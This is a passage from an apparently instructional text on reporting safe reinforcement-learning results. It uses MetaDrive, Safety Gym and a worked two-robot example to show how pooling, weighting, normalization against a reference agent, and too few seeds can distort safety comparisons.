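Pooling all 900 episodes per method gives a catastrophe rate of 27.1% for the baseline and 24.0% for the new method. Weighting the three settings equally gives 23.9% and 26.7%, so the baseline does better. The ranking depends on the weighting because each method has the lower rate in at least one setting. This isn't Simpson's paradox, because both methods had the same number of test episodes in each setting.

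Hard makes up 56% of the pooled episodes because it had the most training seeds. The extra seeds make the Hard estimate more precise, but they give no reason to expect 56% of driving to be on large maps with dense traffic. If a car drove only on Easy and Hard, the new method would have fewer catastrophes overall when Hard made up more than about 60% of its episodes.

The sign of each overall difference is uncertain. If the intervals in the table are roughly symmetric and the settings are independent, the variance formula gives 95% intervals of about −9.7 to +3.4 points for the pooled difference and −4.2 to +9.8 points for the equally weighted one, both of which include zero. Tetteh and Fleming treat the settings separately and claim an improvement only on Hard.

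#### How far the differences survive retraining

The retrained cars differed from the first set by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard, although the method was the same. On the four Hard seeds common to both sets, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the reported improvement of 12.2.

The retrained cars differ from the same baseline by +11.2 points on Easy, −4.8 on Medium and −4.0 on Hard. The new method's disadvantage on Easy is smaller than before, it now beats the baseline on Medium, and its advantage on Hard has shrunk by two thirds. Tetteh and Fleming consider the direction of the Hard result detectable but its size imprecise. That is a fair reading, though the retrained cars make even the direction less certain than the interval suggests.

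Some evidence supports the direction of the difference on both Easy and Hard. The image model scores each scene against written descriptions such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle", and Tetteh and Fleming also trained cars with two other sets of descriptions. All three versions had fewer catastrophes than the baseline on Hard (19.4% to 22.2%) and more on Easy (23.3% to 32.7%). But Tetteh and Fleming compared every version with the same baseline runs. If the three baseline runs on Easy happened to have unusually few catastrophes, all three comparisons would overstate the increase.

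An earlier evaluation found the improvement in a different regime. The catastrophe rate fell from 41.0% to 26.0% on Medium but only from 28.3% to 26.7% on Hard. That evaluation used only 20 episodes per run and predated fixes to the simulator. It also tested different trained policies, so the difference between the two evaluations can't be attributed to the test procedure alone. Still, a claim that a method works in one particular regime needs more support than a claim about its average across regimes, because the best result among several regimes is partly due to luck.

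#### Traffic and map size change together

The new method does better relative to the baseline as traffic gets denser, with differences of +18.7, +2.0 and −12.2 points, but the map also grows from three to seven blocks. The benefit on Hard could come from either change, or from the baseline's higher failure rate, which leaves more room to improve. Tetteh and Fleming therefore draw no conclusion about density.

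Separating the effect of traffic density from that of map size would require a crossed design, with sparse and dense traffic each tested on a small and a large map. If the method helps in dense traffic on both maps, density is the more likely explanation. The published results cover only two of these four combinations, Easy and Hard, which differ in both density and map size.

Harder regimes can also contain different dangers. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a benchmark built on the video game Doom, in which agents see through a first-person camera. In one task, the agent collects weapons and carries them to a delivery zone, incurring a cost if it carries too much. At level 1, the agent can see the whole map. Level 2 adds obstacles that hide the weapons, and level 3 adds acid pits with a high cost for falling in. A violation rate pooled over the levels would mix overloading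 with falling into acid, so a lower rate wouldn't show which one the agent had learned to avoid. Results for this task should therefore separate costs by cause as well as by level.

#### Signs of less active driving on Hard

On Hard, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% of the baseline's. Tetteh and Fleming take this as a sign that some cars drove less, and found that these episodes were concentrated in two training seeds.

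Those episodes have zero cost, so none of them can be a catastrophe. Without them, the new method has 97 catastrophes in 357 episodes (27.2%) and the baseline has 158 in 474 (33.3%), so the gap shrinks from 12.2 to 6.2 percentage points. This check is rough, because some excluded episodes may contain careful driving that earned little reward, but it suggests that inactivity could account for about half of the improvement.

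The return rose from −653 to −468 on Hard, but it is a poor check on activity because it seems to consist mostly of penalties for the same events that the cost counts. Across 36 training runs, mean return and mean cost have a correlation of −0.995. In each of the three settings, the difference in return between the methods is four to five and a half times the difference in cost, with the opposite sign. Distance driven or the share of the route completed would be a better check, as it was for the racing cars.

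### Scores relative to a reference agent

Many benchmarks combine results from tasks whose returns and costs have very different scales. Without rescaling, the tasks with the largest numbers dominate the average. The usual remedy is to divide each result by a reference agent's result on the same task.

For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues use ordinary PPO as the reference. For an agent with mean return J_r, mean episodic cost J_c and cost rate ρ, the three scores are

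$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{ref}}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(10^{-6},\;J_c^{\text{ref}}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho=\frac{\rho}{\rho^{\text{ref}}}.$$

The middle score is how far an agent's cost exceeds the cost limit, relative to how far PPO's does. On average across all 18 environments, with three seeds each, PPO-Lag seems to have a quarter of PPO's return and a quarter of its cost rate.

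#### What the average conceals

Ray and colleagues also publish the averages for smaller groups of environments:

| Environments | PPO-Lag return | PPO-Lag cost rate | CPO return | CPO cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.240 | 0.245 | 0.784 | 0.646 |
| Point (simple robot) | 0.348 | 0.278 | 1.005 | 0.514 |
| Car (wheeled robot) | 0.373 | 0.238 | 0.794 | 0.545 |
| Doggo (four-legged robot) | 0.000 | 0.218 | 0.552 | 0.878 |
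| Level 1 (some hazards) | 0.354 | 0.299 | 0.946 | 0.725 |
| Level 2 (many hazards) | 0.126 | 0.190 | 0.621 | 0.566 |
| Recommended six | 0.380 | 0.323 | 1.021 | 0.677 |

On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lag earns no return and has its lowest cost rate relative to PPO. A third of its good overall safety score therefore comes from environments where it does none of its task. CPO's overall excess over the limit is 0.593, which suggests that it removes about 40% of PPO's excess. But on the four-legged robot, CPO's excess is 1.065, slightly more than PPO's, although PPO has no safety constraint.

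PPO-Lag's relative cost rate is lower at level 2 than at level 1, although level 2 has more hazards. This is because the relative rate is PPO-Lag's rate divided by PPO's, and PPO is far less safe among many hazards. Suppose PPO's rate is 0.06 at level 1 and 0.15 at level 2. PPO-Lag's own rate would then be 0.299 × 0.06 = 0.018 at level 1 and 0.190 × 0.15 = 0.029 at level 2. It would be unsafe more often at level 2, where it would exceed the 0.025 that the cost limit permits. Readers can't tell from a relative score whether an agent meets a limit unless the reference agent's rate is reported too.

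The choice of environments also sets how much each kind counts in an average. For researchers with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six environments, four of which use the simple robot. On these six, CPO's return is 1.021, so it appears to match PPO. On all 18, its return is more than a fifth below PPO's. The four-legged robot is used in a third of the 18 environments but in only one of the six. In the grids that Girstl and colleagues built, the best method with one room was not the best with two or three, so an overall ranking would depend on how many grids of each size were included.

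The choice of reference can even decide which of two agents looks safer:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X, ρ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Agent Y, ρ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Y relative to X | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| X relative to Y | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Whichever of X and Y is the reference, the other appears 25% less safe. A geometric mean (here the square root of the product of the two ratios) avoids this contradiction because it equals 1 either way. But a single environment without violations would make an agent's geometric mean 0, however unsafe the agent is elsewhere.

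#### When the reference cost is close to zero

The number 10⁻⁶ in the formula for the excess prevents division by zero if PPO meets the limit, but the scores can still be absurdly large. If PPO's mean cost is 24 and another agent's is 26, the other agent's excess of 1 is divided by 10⁻⁶, which gives a score of one million. That adds about 56,000 to its average over 18 environments. This didn't happen in Safety Gym, where PPO's average excess score is exactly 1, as it should be if its cost was above the limit in every environment.

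A reference just above the limit causes a similar problem. If PPO's mean cost is 25.5, an agent with a cost of 35 scores 20. If another set of PPO runs gives a mean of 27, the same agent scores 5. The cost-rate score becomes unstable in the same way when PPO rarely commits violations, because its denominator has no lower bound.

The MetaDrive results show a milder case. Relative to the baseline, the catastrophe rate rose by 133.3% on Easy and 7.7% on Medium, and fell by 38.6% on Hard. These changes average to a rise of 34%, but the equally weighted catastrophe rate rose by only 12%, from 23.9% to 26.7%. Easy dominates the average of relative changes because the baseline had so few catastrophes there.

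Relative returns are misleading when the reference return is negative. On Easy, the mean return was −307 for the baseline and −845 for the new method. Dividing the new method's return by the baseline's would give a relative return of 2.75, which would look like a large improvement even though the new method did much worse. Ray and colleagues avoid this by requiring every reference value to be positive.

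Dividing the mean episodic cost by the cost limit is usually a better way to put safety on a common scale. The designer chooses the limit, so it has no sampling error. The ratio is undefined when the limit is zero, so the raw number of unsafe steps must replace it. For reward, the share of completed tasks often needs no reference agent.

### A complete report for two robots

Here is a full set of results for robots A and B from the start of this section. The only reward is 10 for completing a task. Each robot has ten training runs, with 100 test episodes per run in each regime. The intervals are t intervals over the ten runs.

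| | A, calm | B, calm | A, dense | B, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs (seeds) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test episodes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tasks completed | 95% | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Episodes that end in a fall | 2% | 4% | 12% | 90% |
| Return | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean episode length | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| ρ | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 95% interval for ρ | 0.0004 to 0.0016 | 0.0013 to 0.0027 | 0.0164 to 0.0236 | 0.0243 to 0.0357 |
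| Unsafe steps per episode | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe steps per completed task | 0.02 | 0.18 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

A note below the table should define an unsafe step and state the time limit, how the policy picks its actions, and any weights used to calculate an overall figure.

Robot A is the safer choice in both regimes. In calm conditions, it is better on every measure of safety and task performance. In dense traffic, robot B has fewer unsafe steps per episode, 0.6 against 1.6, but only because nine out of ten of its episodes end in a fall after a short distance. B averages ten attempts, 6 unsafe steps and nine falls per completed task, compared with 2 unsafe steps and 0.15 falls for A.

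Even an operator who cares only about the harm per attempt, and won't retry after a fall, doesn't need to choose B to get its 0.6 unsafe steps per task. A can match that figure in dense traffic by accepting only three out of eight tasks and staying parked for the rest. It would then average 0.375 × 1.6 = 0.6 unsafe steps per task offered and complete 30% of the tasks, three times as many as B.

Suppose 70% of the parcels have to be delivered in calm conditions and 30% in dense traffic. Robot A then averages 0.7 × 0.021 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.61 unsafe steps per delivered parcel overall, and B averages 1.92.

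#### Columns that the verdict depends on

Omitting the split by regime distorts the comparison most. When the regimes are pooled, B has a lower violation rate than A (0.0076 against 0.0162), fewer unsafe steps per episode (0.38 against 0.81) and fewer unsafe steps per completed task (760/1,000 = 0.76 against 1,620/1,750 = 0.93). Nine out of ten tasks that B completes are calm ones, so its record in dense traffic has little weight in the pooled figure per task. Dividing by completed tasks corrects for idleness and early falls only if the report also separates the regimes.

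If the table separates the regimes but reports only unsafe steps per episode, B looks safer than A in dense traffic. Adding either the completion rate or the mean episode length would correct this. Readers could use the completion rate to calculate that A has 2 unsafe steps per completed task and B has 6, or use the mean episode length to calculate violation rates of 0.020 for A and 0.030 for B.

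The number of training runs affects whether the differences can be distinguished from chance. With ten runs per robot, the 95% interval for B's rate minus A's is 0.0001 to 0.0019 in calm conditions and 0.0036 to 0.0164 in dense traffic. The calm interval excludes zero even though the two robots' separate intervals overlap, so a report should also give the interval for the difference. With three runs per robot and the same spread between runs, the intervals would be about −0.001 to 0.003 and −0.006 to 0.026. Even if every rate in the table were the same, the test would not establish that A is safer in either regime.
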